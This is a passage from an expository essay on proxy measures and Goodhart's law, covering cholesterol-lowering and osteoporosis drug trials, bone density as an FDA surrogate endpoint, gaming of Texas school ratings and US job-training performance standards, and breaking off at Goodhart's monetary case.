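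Clofibrate lowered cholesterol by about 9%, less than the 15% the investigators had expected. Over an average of five years, 167 men on the drug had a major coronary event, compared with 208 in the high-cholesterol control group. This 20% drop was what earlier observational studies predicted for a 9% fall in cholesterol. But the whole reduction was in non-fatal events, with 36 men on the drug and 34 in the control group dying of heart attacks. In total, 162 men in the clofibrate group and 127 in the control group died of any cause during the trial or within a year of leaving it. The risk ratio is 1.27, with an approximate confidence interval from 1.01 to 1.59. As in ACCORD, the treated group had fewer non-fatal heart attacks but more deaths.

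Most of the extra deaths had causes other than heart disease. Clofibrate increases the amount of cholesterol in bile, where it can form gallstones. Surgeons removed the gallbladders of 59 men in the clofibrate group and 24 in the control group. Diseases of the liver, gallbladder and intestines killed 19 men on the drug and 7 controls. But after adjustment for age, men with naturally low cholesterol died of these diseases almost as often as the men on clofibrate. Oliver, Heady and colleagues therefore suspected that the high-cholesterol controls had unusually few of these deaths by chance.

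Clofibrate probably did harm, but longer follow-up left the size and mechanism of that harm uncertain. *W.H.O. cooperative trial on primary prevention of ischaemic heart disease using clofibrate* (1980) reported 25% more deaths in the clofibrate group after almost ten years, spread over heart disease, stroke, cancer and other illnesses. The excess had no detectable relation to how far cholesterol had fallen or how long the men had taken the drug. This is evidence against low cholesterol as the cause, but it also doesn't support a toxic effect that builds up with use. *WHO cooperative trial on primary prevention of ischaemic heart disease with clofibrate* (Oliver, Heady and colleagues, 1984) reported that the excess had shrunk to 11%, or 70 deaths, by the end of 1982.

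Two later drug trials had more encouraging results for heart disease. *Undertreatment or Overtreatment With Statins* reports that cholestyramine, which traps bile acids in the gut, cut deaths from coronary heart disease by 24%. Gemfibrozil, a chemical relative of clofibrate, cut the incidence of the disease by 34%. Total deaths hardly differed between the groups in either trial. In the cholestyramine trial, 68 people died on the drug and 71 in the comparison group; in the gemfibrozil trial, the figures were 45 and 42. By the early 1990s, some reviewers suspected that lowering cholesterol merely replaced coronary deaths with deaths from cancer and violence.

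The Scandinavian Simvastatin Survival Study (4S) answered that suspicion in 1994. Simvastatin is a statin. Statins block an enzyme that the liver uses to make cholesterol, so the liver takes up more LDL from the blood. *Randomised trial of cholesterol lowering in 4444 patients with coronary heart disease* reports that the drug lowered total cholesterol by 25% and LDL cholesterol by 35%. Over a median of 5.4 years, 182 patients on simvastatin died, compared with 256 on placebo, a relative risk of 0.70 (confidence interval 0.58 to 0.85). There were 111 coronary deaths on simvastatin and 189 on placebo, while deaths from causes outside the heart and blood vessels were almost equal, at 46 on simvastatin and 49 on placebo.

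The first push, with clofibrate, did harm and the second, with statins, did good, which is the reverse of what happens to the student who studies too hard. The risk ratio for death was 1.81 times as high with clofibrate as with simvastatin, with an approximate interval of 1.34 to 2.44, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the patients differed. Everyone in 4S, the simvastatin trial, already had heart disease, so there were more coronary deaths to prevent.

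The Scottish trial WOSCOPS allows a fairer comparison, since its 6,595 men had never had a heart attack. Pravastatin, another statin, reduced their risk of death by 22%, according to *Landscape of Statin as a Cornerstone in Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease*. This result fell just short of statistical significance, but the contrast with clofibrate remains. Clofibrate's risk ratio was 1.62 times pravastatin's, with an interval from 1.15 to 2.29.

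### Torcetrapib and the drugs that followed

Statins lower LDL cholesterol but raise HDL cholesterol only slightly. Torcetrapib was expected to change both. It blocks cholesteryl ester transfer protein (CETP), which moves cholesterol out of HDL and into LDL and similar particles. Several population studies had linked gene variants that weaken CETP with less heart disease, and *Unravelling HDL* mentions a group of Ashkenazi Jews in whom such a variant was associated with exceptionally long life.

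The ILLUMINATE trial enrolled 15,067 patients at high cardiovascular risk. All of them took atorvastatin, a statin, and half also took torcetrapib. *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors* reports that HDL cholesterol in the torcetrapib group rose from 49 to 83 milligrams per decilitre. LDL cholesterol fell by 25%. Both changes were in the direction doctors wanted. In December 2006, after a median of 550 days, the investigators stopped the trial because 93 patients on torcetrapib had died, compared with 59 on atorvastatin alone. The hazard ratio was 1.58 for death (confidence interval 1.14 to 2.19) and 1.25 for major cardiovascular events (1.09 to 1.44). *Improving Assessment of Drug Safety Through Proteomics* reports absolute increases of 0.4 percentage points in deaths and 1.2 in cardiovascular events.

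Later drugs lowered LDL cholesterol by other routes. Ezetimibe reduces cholesterol absorption in the gut. In the IMPROVE-IT trial (2015), which added it to simvastatin in 18,144 patients, the hazard ratio was 0.94 for cardiovascular events and 0.99 for death. PCSK9 inhibitors are antibodies against a protein that destroys the receptors the liver uses to capture LDL. Two of them, evolocumab and alirocumab, each reduced cardiovascular events by 15% when added to statins, in the FOURIER (2017) and ODYSSEY OUTCOMES (2018) trials.

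The table gives an effect ratio for each drug, which is the percentage change in risk divided by the change in cholesterol in millimoles per litre (mmol/L). The ratio is positive if risk fell with cholesterol and negative if risk rose as cholesterol fell. Cholesterol is total cholesterol for clofibrate, all cholesterol except HDL for anacetrapib (a later CETP inhibitor), and LDL cholesterol for the other drugs.

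| Drug and trial | Fall in cholesterol (mmol/L) | Cardiovascular events | Deaths | Effect ratio, events | Effect ratio, deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clofibrate, WHO trial | 0.58 | −20% | +27% | +34 | −47 |
| Simvastatin, 4S | 1.75 | −34% | −30% | +19 | +17 |
| Pravastatin, WOSCOPS | 1.3 | −31% | −22% | +24 | +17 |
| Torcetrapib, ILLUMINATE | 0.52 | +25% | +58% | −48 | −112 |
| Ezetimibe, IMPROVE-IT | 0.41 | −6% | −1% | +15 | +2 |
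| Evolocumab, FOURIER | 1.45 | −15% | +4% | +10 | −3 |
| Anacetrapib, REVEAL | 0.44 | −9% | No clear change | +20 | Not calculated |
| Alirocumab, ODYSSEY OUTCOMES | 1.25 | −15% | −15% | +12 | +12 |

These ratios are rough, because the trials counted different events over different periods, and dividing by a small fall in cholesterol magnifies any error. The ratio for deaths with torcetrapib could plausibly be anywhere from −27 to −229. Even so, seven of the eight ratios for cardiovascular events are positive, the exception being torcetrapib. The ratios for deaths are much less consistent.

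The size of the fall in cholesterol is unlikely to explain the reversal. Statins lowered cholesterol more than clofibrate did, so in principle small falls could be harmful and large ones beneficial. But ezetimibe lowered it less than clofibrate did, and its trial recorded about 2,400 deaths, with practically equal mortality in the two groups. The comparison isn't exact, because the ezetimibe patients started with much lower cholesterol.

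Evolocumab reduced deaths in FOURIER less than its effect on LDL cholesterol would predict. Pooled statin trials suggest about 10% fewer deaths for each mmol/L reduction in LDL, which would mean about 14% fewer in FOURIER. The trial's confidence interval, from 9% fewer deaths to 19% more, excludes that. But patients took the drug for only about two years, and the benefit of lower LDL grows with time. Alirocumab was associated with fewer deaths after almost three years, though the trial's plan for statistical testing did not allow a firm claim about deaths.

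### How LDL came to be accepted as a cause

Statins lower LDL cholesterol but also reduce inflammation, so their benefit alone doesn't show that LDL causes heart disease. If many treatments that lower LDL by different mechanisms produce the same benefit per unit of reduction, their other effects become a less convincing explanation, because those effects would have to be just the right size in each treatment to produce the match.

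In 2016, Silverman and colleagues tested this with a meta-regression, which relates the effect found in each trial to some feature of the trial. Across 49 trials with 312,175 participants, they related the fall in LDL cholesterol to the change in major vascular events. In statin trials, each 1 mmol/L reduction in LDL was associated with 23% fewer events. The figure was 25% for four other approaches that also lead the liver to take up more LDL: diet, drugs that trap bile acids, ezetimibe, and an operation that bypasses the end of the small intestine. The operation is especially informative because it has little in common with a statin except its effect on cholesterol.

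This works like the overidentification test, with each treatment as an instrument. Statins and the four other approaches passed because their estimates were almost the same. CETP inhibitors failed because their effect on LDL predicted about 10% fewer events, but the trials available in 2016 showed no reduction. Fibrates, the family that includes clofibrate, prevented more vascular events than their effect on LDL predicted. That doesn't show that clofibrate is safe, because the analysis excluded deaths from other causes.

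Genetic studies used a different kind of push: inherited gene variants, which serve as instruments in Mendelian randomisation. Chance decides which of a parent's two copies of a gene a child receives, much as it assigns patients to treatments in a trial. If a variant lowers LDL cholesterol and its carriers have less heart disease, LDL is probably a cause of the disease, provided the variant is a valid instrument. Researchers usually have to adjust for ancestry, which can be related to both the variant and heart disease.

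Some of these variants lie in the genes for the proteins that statins, ezetimibe and PCSK9 inhibitors act on, so comparing carriers with non-carriers is in effect a natural trial of those drugs. In 2012, Ference and colleagues used variants in six genes and found that each mmol/L lower LDL cholesterol was associated with about 55% less coronary heart disease, more than twice the benefit seen with statins. Carriers have lower LDL from birth, while most trials last about five years, so the effect ratio depends on both the size and the duration of the push.

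Drugs may have side effects that gene variants lack, and gene variants may affect development in ways that drugs given to adults do not. Because the trials and the genetic studies have different weaknesses, their agreement is the best reason to think that LDL cholesterol causes heart disease. Some ways of lowering LDL may still not help, since clofibrate and torcetrapib both lowered cholesterol and more patients died.

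### Why the same tests failed for HDL

HDL cholesterol had looked just as promising in observational studies, but trials of niacin, a vitamin that raises HDL and lowers LDL, were disappointing. In the Coronary Drug Project, an early trial in male heart attack survivors, mortality after 15 years was 11% lower among those assigned to niacin. Later trials tested niacin added to statins. AIM-HIGH (3,414 patients) found a hazard ratio of 1.02 for cardiovascular events, and HPS2-THRIVE (25,673 patients) found a rate ratio of 0.96 (confidence interval 0.90 to 1.03).

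*Evidence-based goals in LDL-C reduction* suggests that harmful side effects of niacin may have cancelled the benefit, or that the extra HDL did not work properly. Niacin can damage the liver and raise blood sugar. These trials therefore could not show whether HDL itself was useless, so researchers turned to genetics to find out.

In 2012, Voight and colleagues studied a variant of the LIPG gene that raises HDL cholesterol while leaving LDL almost unchanged. About 2.6% of people carried it. Based on observational data, their higher HDL should have lowered their risk of heart attack by 13%. Across 116,320 people, the odds ratio was 0.99 (confidence interval 0.88 to 1.11), where 1 means that carriers and non-carriers had the same odds of a heart attack. A combination of 14 variants that raise HDL gave no clear benefit either, while variants that raise LDL increased the risk of heart attack,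 as expected.

*Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition for Preventing Cardiovascular Events* (Armitage, Holmes and Preiss, 2019) reviews several studies of the CETP gene that support the same conclusion. People with a variant that disables one copy of the gene had higher HDL and lower LDL cholesterol, and their odds of coronary heart disease were 30% lower. Either change in cholesterol could explain the lower odds. In a Chinese study of more than 150,000 people, however, CETP variants raised HDL cholesterol strongly without lowering LDL cholesterol, and carriers had about as many vascular events as everyone else.

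The drug dalcetrapib showed a similar pattern in a randomised trial of 15,871 patients. It blocks CETP only weakly, so it raised HDL cholesterol by about 25% without affecting LDL. The hazard ratio for cardiovascular events was 1.04 (confidence interval 0.93 to 1.16). Niacin, dalcetrapib and the gene variants all raised HDL cholesterol with no clear benefit from the rise. HDL cholesterol is probably only a marker of good health, although HDL particles could still have benefits that this measurement does not capture.

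Mendelian randomisation has since had its own setback. Lipoprotein(a) is an LDL-like particle whose level depends mainly on genes, and genetic studies had long supported it as a cause of heart disease. The Lp(a)HORIZON trial tested pelacarsen, a drug designed to lower lipoprotein(a), in 8,323 patients with heart or vascular disease. The American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026) reports that the drug lowered lipoprotein(a) by an average of 78%. But Campbell (2026), in *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray*, reports that it did not significantly reduce the combined count of cardiovascular deaths, heart attacks, strokes and urgent coronary procedures.

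The result does not prove the genetic studies wrong. Lowering lipoprotein(a) in middle or old age may come too late to undo decades of damage. The genes may also affect the heart in ways that don't involve lipoprotein(a). Either way, a genetic study estimates the effect of a lifelong difference in lipoprotein(a), not the effect of starting treatment at 65.

### Torcetrapib's side route and its successors

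Researchers soon found a side effect that could explain the deaths with torcetrapib. The drug raises aldosterone, a hormone that makes the kidneys retain sodium and lose potassium. Systolic blood pressure rose by about 5 mmHg in ILLUMINATE. *Emerging therapeutic strategies to enhance HDL function* notes that this effect does not depend on CETP, so other drugs that block the protein need not share it. The best evidence is that torcetrapib also raised blood pressure in rats, which have no CETP.

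The rise in blood pressure alone is too small to account for torcetrapib's harm. The British and Irish Hypertension Society's estimate implies about 11% more cardiovascular events for a rise of 5 mmHg, while the fall in LDL cholesterol should have prevented about 13% of events. Together these imply a hazard ratio of about 0.97, but the ratio in the trial was 1.25. Aldosterone may also damage the heart and arteries directly, or torcetrapib may have some other harmful effect.

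*High-Density Lipoprotein* argues that an off-target effect is highly unlikely to explain the harm, because it would have had to cancel a 25% benefit from lower LDL and a 75% benefit from higher HDL, and then increase mortality by 25%. This calculation assumes that raising HDL protects the heart, which the genetic studies give little reason to believe. Without that benefit, a harmful off-target effect is much more plausible. The paper also gives the wrong figure for mortality, since deaths rose by 58% and cardiovascular events by 25%.

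Evacetrapib, the next strong CETP inhibitor, did not raise blood pressure. In a trial of 12,092 patients, it more than doubled HDL cholesterol and appeared to lower LDL cholesterol by 37%, but the hazard ratio for cardiovascular events was 1.01 (interval 0.92 to 1.11). Part of the explanation, according to Armitage and colleagues, is that apolipoprotein B, which indicates the number of LDL and similar particles, fell by only 19%. The drug had reduced the cholesterol in each particle as well as the number of particles, and the number seems to matter more for the heart. LDL cholesterol is therefore a proxy too, and a CETP inhibitor can lower it partly in a way that does little good. Armitage and colleagues estimate that a 9% reduction in events would have been realistic in a trial stopped after little more than two years.

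Anacetrapib had a longer trial, REVEAL, which followed about 30,000 patients for four years. Major vascular events fell by 9%, close to the 11% expected from the change in cholesterol, based on statin trials. *Hyperalphalipoproteinemia and Beyond* overlooks this result when it describes torcetrapib's successors as having no effect on cardiovascular outcomes. But the benefit was small and the drug builds up in body fat, so its maker did not seek approval.

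Torcetrapib and anacetrapib are the most closely matched of these drugs. Both block CETP, both lowered non-HDL cholesterol by about 0.5 mmol/L, and patients in both trials were taking atorvastatin. Yet the risk ratio for cardiovascular events was 1.37 times as high with torcetrapib (approximate interval 1.18 to 1.60). The cholesterol level cannot explain a difference that large, so it must come mainly from torcetrapib's other effects.

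The newest drug of this class, obicetrapib, is still in its main outcome trial, PREVAIL. The trial has about 10,000 patients with established cardiovascular disease, and an independent board should review interim results in early 2027, according to MarketBeat's *NewAmsterdam Pharma Maps Obicetrapib Strategy as PREVAIL Interim Nears*. In BROADWAY, a one-year trial that mainly measured LDL cholesterol, the drug's developer, NewAmsterdam Pharma, found 21% fewer cardiovascular events, but the events were too few to rule out chance. NewAmsterdam Pharma (2026) called the overall event rate in PREVAIL encouraging, but that rate combines treated and untreated patients, so it can't show whether the drug works.

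Detecting a drug's off-target effects earlier would make such trials safer. *Forecasting off-target drug toxicity using proteomic and genetic data* examines blood that 494 ILLUMINATE participants gave before treatment and again three months later. Half of them later had a cardiovascular event or died. Measuring many proteins at once could reveal effects that a cholesterol test misses, although each protein would be another proxy.

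### Fluoride and alendronate for weak bones

Osteoporosis makes bones thin and easy to break, especially in women after the menopause. Doctors measure bone mineral density with low-dose X-rays. Women with denser bones have fewer fractures, so a drug that increases density ought to prevent them.

Sodium fluoride increases bone density more than almost any other drug. In a trial reported in 1990, Riggs and colleagues randomly assigned 202 women with osteoporosis and earlier spinal fractures to 75 milligrams of fluoride a day or a placebo. All of them also took calcium. Over four years, bone density in the lower spine rose by 35% in the fluoride group. But the women on fluoride had 163 new spinal fractures, compared with 136 on placebo, a difference that could be due to chance. They also had 72 fractures outside the spine, compared with 24 on placebo, and many of these were incomplete stress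 fractures.

Alendronate, which slows the cells that break down old bone, raised bone density much less but prevented far more fractures. In the Fracture Intervention Trial, published in 1996, investigators gave it or a placebo to 2,027 women who already had a spinal fracture. After three years, spinal density was 6.2% higher with alendronate. X-rays showed new spinal fractures in 8% of the women taking it and 15% of those on placebo. Hip fractures fell by about half, and all fractures outside the spine fell by 20%, though the 20% result was of borderline significance.

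| | Sodium fluoride | Alendronate |
|---|---|---|
| Change in spinal density | +35% | +6.2% |
| Change in new spinal fractures | +20%, possibly chance | −47% |
| Effect ratio, spinal fractures | +0.6 | −7.6 |
| Change in fractures outside the spine | +200% | −20% |
| Effect ratio, fractures outside the spine | +5.7 | −3.2 |

Here the effect ratio is the percentage change in fractures for each 1% increase in bone density, so a negative ratio means that fractures fell as density rose. The fluoride figures count fractures and the alendronate figures count women who had them, but this difference can't explain why the two drugs' ratios have opposite signs for fractures outside the spine.

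The usual explanation is that fluoride produces poor-quality bone. Bone's strength depends on how its mineral and protein are arranged as well as on how much mineral it contains. Fluoride enters the mineral crystals and changes their size and shape. It also stimulates new bone growth, but some of the new bone hardens incompletely. Most of the gain in density was in the spongy bone inside the spine. In the forearm, where the bone is mainly a dense outer shell, density fell by 4%, so fluoride may have strengthened some parts of the skeleton at the expense of others. The scan measures how much mineral is present and cannot distinguish normal bone from abnormal bone.

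The very large gain in density could also have been harmful in itself, as expected if the response is curved. Trials with smaller gains make this less likely to be the full explanation. In 2000, Haguenauer and colleagues pooled trials of fluoride in which spinal density after four years was about 16% higher than in the comparison groups. Although this gain was more than twice that produced by alendronate, spinal fractures did not clearly decrease, and the risk of other fractures was 85% higher. The increase in fracture risk came mainly from high doses in quick-release form, so a moderate dose in another form might be less harmful.

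Continuing alendronate pushes bone density further by the same means. In the FLEX trial, 1,099 women who had taken the drug for about five years received either more of it or a placebo for another five. Those who continued had spines 3.7% denser than those of the women who stopped. The extra density still protected the spine, where doctors diagnosed fractures in 2.4% of the women who continued and 5.3% of those who stopped. It had no detectable effect on fractures elsewhere, which occurred in 19% of both groups. Very long treatment also increases the risk of an unusual kind of thigh bone fracture, though it remains rare.

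### Bone density as a surrogate endpoint

After fluoride, drug developers had to show that a new treatment prevented fractures, which takes large trials lasting two to five years. Researchers therefore asked whether a change in bone density could predict the effect on fractures across many drugs. In 2019, Bouxsein and colleagues combined 38 placebo-controlled trials and found that larger gains in density went with larger reductions in fractures. A 2% gain at the hip corresponded to 28% fewer spinal fractures and 16% fewer hip fractures. A 6% gain corresponded to 66% fewer spinal fractures and 40% fewer hip fractures.

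Black and colleagues followed in 2020 with data on 91,779 individual patients in 23 trials. Changes in hip density accounted for 73% of the variation between trials in the effect on spinal fractures, but only 41% for hip fractures. They also calculated that, in a future trial, a 1.4% gain in hip density over two years would make a reduction in spinal fractures almost certain, and a 3.2% gain would do the same for hip fractures.

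This work was part of the SABRE project, which collected data from 52 randomised trials with 160,000 patients, according to FemTech Insider's *FDA Qualifies Bone Mineral Density as Surrogate Endpoint for Osteoporosis Drug Trials* (2026). ASBMR's *FDA Qualifies First Surrogate Endpoint for Use in Osteoporosis Clinical Trials* (2025) credits the project with persuading the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which accepted hip density as a validated surrogate endpoint on 19 December 2025. IFP's *Proxy Praxis* notes that the effort took 12 years and that no other surrogate endpoint has passed through the same FDA programme.

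The FDA's (2025) decision covers only late-stage trials in postmenopausal women with osteoporosis who are at risk of fracture. In these trials, developers may use the percentage change in total hip bone density after 24 months instead of counting fractures. The announcement doesn't restrict the endpoint to drugs that resemble earlier ones.

Measuring bone density at the hip instead of the spine would not necessarily have revealed the problem with fluoride. In the 1990 trial, density at the neck of the thigh bone, which is part of the hip measurement, rose by about 12% over four years. Even a third of that gain after two years would have exceeded both of Black and colleagues' thresholds. The thresholds hold for a new drug only if it affects bone quality in much the same way as the drugs in the pooled trials, which a drug that builds bone by an unfamiliar mechanism may not do.

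Developers can still record fractures as a safety check in trials designed around density. A trial of 202 women was big enough to show that fractures tripled with fluoride. But to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 15% to 18% in the share of women with a fracture, a trial would need about 2,400 women in each group. Needing that many women would largely defeat the purpose of using density.

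## School ratings, job-training targets and control of the money supply

Teachers, training agencies and banks know which number counts and can choose how to change it, whereas a drug acts on arteries and bones in the same way whichever measurement doctors care about. A second push on the same number may have a different effect from the first because people have found an easier way to respond.

### Two thresholds for Texas high schools

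From 1993, Texas rated its public high schools by the share of tenth-graders (mostly aged 15 or 16) who passed state exams in maths, reading and writing. The ratings were Low-Performing, Acceptable, Recognized and Exemplary. A Low-Performing school faced an evaluation that could end in dismissals or closure, while a high rating brought prestige and up to $5,000. Local newspapers printed the results.

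To be rated Acceptable in 1995, a school needed a pass rate of at least 25% in each subject. The state raised this threshold by five percentage points a year, to 50% in 2000. The threshold for Recognized was 70% at first, 75% in 1997 and 80% from 1998. Both thresholds applied separately to white, Black, Hispanic and poor students if the group made up at least a tenth of the school, and the weakest result decided the rating. In more than 90% of cases, the weakest result was in maths.

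Pass rates rose quickly, and in tenth-grade maths they went from 57% for students who started high school in 1994 to 78% for those who started in 2000. But the exam became easier between 1995 and 1998, and studies of similar systems had found that scores on a rewarded test can rise sharply while scores on an unrewarded test of the same material barely change. A rise in the pass rate, which is the proxy here, therefore doesn't show that students gained anything lasting.

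In *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings*, Deming, Cohodes and colleagues (2016) therefore linked the school records of 887,713 students who started high school between 1995 and 1999 to their college records and their earnings at about age 25.

They could not compare Texas with a similar state that had no ratings, so they compared cohorts within the same school. They used earlier scores and background to predict each student's chance of passing, then averaged these predictions for each group of students in each school and compared the averages with each year's thresholds. A school with a predicted pass rate of 35% and a standard error of 2.5 points would have had a 50% chance of an Acceptable rating in 1997, when the threshold was 35%, but less than a 5% chance in 1998, when it was 40%. A cohort with some risk of a Low-Performing rating counted as under pressure,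 and one with practically no risk counted as safe.

In the main analysis, each school had a single prediction for all five cohorts, so only the state's changes to the thresholds could move a cohort from safe to at risk. Deming and colleagues also adjusted for students' earlier scores and for anything that affected all of Texas in a given year. They assigned students to the first high school they attended, so a school could not improve its results in the study by getting rid of weak students.

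### Gains at one threshold and losses at the other

The risk of a Low-Performing rating raised the share of students who passed maths on time by 0.8 percentage points, the share who attended a four-year college by 0.6 points and the share who earned a bachelor's degree by about 0.4 points. The chance of a Recognized rating had no clear effect on any of these. These are averages, and the effects were much larger for the roughly 37% of students who had failed an eighth-grade exam.

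| Effect on students who had failed an eighth-grade exam | Risk of Low-Performing | Chance of Recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Passed tenth-grade maths on time | +4.7 points | −0.4 points, possibly chance |
| Attended a four-year college | +1.9 points | −1.8 points |
| Earned a bachelor's degree | +1.3 points | −0.7 points |
| Annual earnings at 25 | +$298 | −$748 |
| Maths courses completed (out of four) | +0.07 | −0.11 |
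| Newly placed in special education | −0.3 points | +2.4 points |

Students in this group earned about $14,000 a year on average at 25, so the gain was about 2% and the loss about 5%. The two effects on earnings differ by $1,046. If the estimates are independent, that is about four times the standard error of the difference, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. Neither pressure had a clear long-run effect on students who had passed their eighth-grade exams.

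Two further checks support the gains at the lower threshold. When a school first came under threat, college attendance rose by about 0.9 points and earnings by about $300, though the earnings estimate was only borderline significant. There was no sign that either had been rising faster beforehand. The effects were close to zero in schools that would have been at risk if their weak group of students had not been slightly too small to count, so merely having such a group does not explain the gains.

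For the students in the table, the effect ratio at the lower threshold was about $63 of annual earnings per percentage point on the pass rate. A ratio for the higher threshold would be meaningless because the change in the pass rate was indistinguishable from zero. But that pass rate includes students whose results the state ignored. The official rate, which excludes them, may well have risen, and the two pressures would have diverging effects in the strict sense only if it did.

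### Why schools exempted weak students

Special-education students could take the exam, but their results did not count towards the rating, and they could graduate without passing it. A school could therefore raise its official pass rate by placing weak students in special education.

Suppose N students count towards the rating and a share p of them pass. Teaching one more student to pass raises the pass rate by 1/N. Exempting a student who would have failed raises it by p/(N − 1), or roughly p times as much. An exemption therefore raises the pass rate about a third as much as teaching a student to pass when the rate is 35%, and almost four-fifths as much when it is 78%.

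If 78 of 100 students pass, the school can reach 80% by teaching two more to pass or by exempting three who would fail. If 80 of 200 pass, reaching 45% takes ten more passes or 23 exemptions. The higher threshold makes exemption more attractive, even when the schools are otherwise alike.

In Texas, schools near the two rating thresholds differed in how many weak students they had. Cohorts near the Recognized threshold averaged 114 students, of whom 84% had passed eighth-grade maths and about 18 had not. Near the Low-Performing threshold, the average cohort had 212 students and a pass rate of 56%, which left about 93 who had not passed. A school with 18 weak students could solve most of its problem by exempting several of them, but a school with 93 had to improve its teaching.

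At schools near the Recognized threshold, weak students were 2.4 percentage points more likely to enter special education, which more than doubled the usual rate of 2%. Both the placements and the later harm were greater where fewer students had failed an eighth-grade exam. At the lower threshold, the gains increased with the size of the cohort and the number of weak students. This is evidence that the method mattered, because schools facing the same kind of pressure affected students differently depending on how easy it was to exempt them.

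Exempted students may have ended up in easier courses and learned less. Weak students in schools trying to earn the higher rating took fewer maths courses, although slightly more of them seemed to graduate, mainly with special-education diplomas. When Deming and colleagues adjusted for special-education status in tenth grade, the long-run losses disappeared, which suggests that the exemptions may explain them. But the pressure on schools had changed who was in special education, and the students whom schools chose to exempt may have differed from other weak students in ways not recorded in the data.

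The size of the losses also suggests that exemption cannot be the whole explanation. If only the extra 2.4% of weak students who were exempted had been harmed, an average loss of $748 across all weak students would mean that each of them lost about $31,000, more than twice what such students earned. Each would also have had to complete 4.4 fewer maths courses, more than the four that the study counted. Either the estimates are too large or other weak students were harmed as well. For example, schools that exempted some students might have moved others to easier courses.

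### What the Texas comparison cannot exclude

Every cohort, including the safe ones, attended a rated school, so the comparison shows the effect of additional pressure but not whether students would have been better off without ratings. If a school moved its best teachers from a safe cohort to one at risk, part of the apparent gain would be the safe cohort's loss. Deming and colleagues tested this by comparing only the first and last cohorts, who would normally not have been in school at the same time, and found similar results.

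The two thresholds are also hard to compare, because few schools were near both, and those near the higher one were smaller and richer and had fewer minority students. We therefore cannot infer from the study what the higher threshold would have done in a large, poor school. There is also less data on the higher threshold, which changed only twice. In a second analysis, which also used changes in the students entering each school, the losses remained, but the gains at the lower threshold were spread more evenly between weak and strong students.

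The records cover only Texas, so a student who moved away could look like one who neither worked nor attended college. About 13% of students had no recorded earnings or college attendance, but neither pressure clearly changed this share. Earnings at 25 could also understate the gains and losses over a whole career, because a degree may raise earnings mostly later in life.

### A test for rewarded measures in job training

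Under the Job Training Partnership Act of 1982, the United States government paid local agencies to train disadvantaged people for work. States gave extra money to agencies that met performance standards, such as the share of trainees who had a job at the end. The government's goal was value added, meaning a trainee's later earnings minus what the same person would have earned without the programme. An agency could do well on the employment measure by choosing applicants who would have found work anyway.

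Courty and Marschke (2008), in *A General Test for Distortions in Performance Measures*, test for distortion without having to observe anyone gaming a measure. They compare how closely the measure is associated with the organisation's goal before and after the organisation begins to reward performance on it. A weaker association afterwards indicates distortion. An organisation can make the same comparison when it increases an existing reward, so in principle the test applies to a second push as well as a first.

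The reasoning resembles that of Frankel and Kartik's model, in which people differ in how well they can manipulate their data. Suppose agencies differ in value added, with a variance of 1, and the measure P equals value added plus independent noise, also with a variance of 1. An agency that scores 4 points above average will then add, on average, 2 points more value than the average agency. Suppose the government then rewards P, and agencies inflate it by amounts that are unrelated to value added and have a variance of 2. The same score now predicts an advantage of only 1 point, because the slope of value added on P has fallen from 1/2 to 1/4.

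Measuring value added is the hard part. Job training offered a rare opportunity to do so because researchers in the National JTPA Study had randomly assigned eligible applicants to training or to a comparison group. *A General Test of Gaming* (Courty and Marschke, 2004), an earlier version of the work, reported evidence consistent with a fall in the correlation. But support for distortion in the job-training measures was weak, so the result is more useful as an illustration of the method than as proof that the measures failed.

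The test can also miss distortion. If every agency inflated its score by 11 points, the entire increase would be false, but the scores would rank agencies as before and predict differences in value added equally well, so the slope would stay at 1/2. The association can also weaken without gaming. If the reward led the weakest agencies to catch up, and the variance of value added fell from 1 to 1/3 while the noise stayed the same, the slope would again fall to 1/4, even though average value added had risen.

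### How agencies raised each measure

A chapter by Courty and Marschke in *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues, 2011) gives more direct evidence, drawn from what the job-training agencies did. They distinguish accounting manipulation, which raises the measure without affecting the goal, from gaming, which raises the measure and harms the goal. They also describe marginal misallocation, which does some good but less than the same money or time would have done elsewhere.

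An agency could wait up to 90 days after training ended to report whether a trainee had a job. Agencies quickly reported the trainees who had jobs and kept the others on the books in the hope that they would find work. This raised the reported employment rate from 47.0% to 58.3% without any change in the training.

Near the end of the financial year, an agency also had to decide how many of its unemployed trainees to report before the deadline. Suppose it has already reported 100 trainees, 66 of them with jobs, and has 20 unemployed trainees left to report. If the standard is 60%, it can report 10 of them now and still qualify, since 66/110 is exactly 60%, then report the other 10 next year.

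If the government raises the standard to 65%, the agency can report only one of the 20 unemployed trainees and still meet it, with a rate of 65.3%. If the standard rises to 70%, the agency cannot meet it. It then does best to report all 20 this year so that they don't count against it next year, and its reported rate drops to 55%. Raising the standard moderately therefore raises the proxy, and raising it further lowers the proxy, although the same people have the same jobs throughout. These figures are invented, but Courty and Marschke found that agencies did follow this pattern. Those far above or far below the standard reported unemployed trainees sooner.

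Such behaviour probably took time and money away from training. Agencies were more likely to cut training short in June, when the year ended. The programme also did less for the earnings of people trained in June, and of people trained by agencies that manipulated the timing more. The comparison between agencies is less convincing, because badly run agencies might both manipulate more and train people worse.

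In 1990, officials replaced the measures taken at the end of training with measures taken about three months later. They also phased out a measure of cost per job because they believed it discouraged longer training. The table shows how agencies responded, or how officials thought they responded.

| Measure | Response | Likely effect on trainees |
|---|---|---|
| Employment at the end of training | Delay reporting people without jobs | None directly, but less time for training |
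| Wage at the end of training | Report people before a move to a lower-paid job, or after a move to a better-paid one | None directly |
| Cost per job | Offer short, cheap help with finding work (officials' belief) | Some benefit, but less than from longer training |
| Employment three months later | Help with transport and similar support until the date of the check | Some benefit, perhaps short-lived |

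The new measures made delayed reporting less useful, but they gave agencies a reason to keep people in work until the day employment was measured. About a quarter of trainees with a job at the end of training had left it three months later, so agencies could gain from supporting trainees temporarily. This was a push on a new proxy rather than a second push on the old one, and the evidence that agencies responded this way is only suggestive. Heckman and colleagues note a 2002 government report that found similar problems in the programme's successor.

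### Goodhart's own case

Goodhart was an adviser at the Bank of England when he wrote his 1975 article. In the 1960s, economists had estimated equations relating the amount of money people held to their incomes and to interest rates. If these relations were stable, the Bank could choose an interest rate, predict how fast money would grow, and so influence spending and inflation. Here the growth of money was the proxy and inflation was the target.

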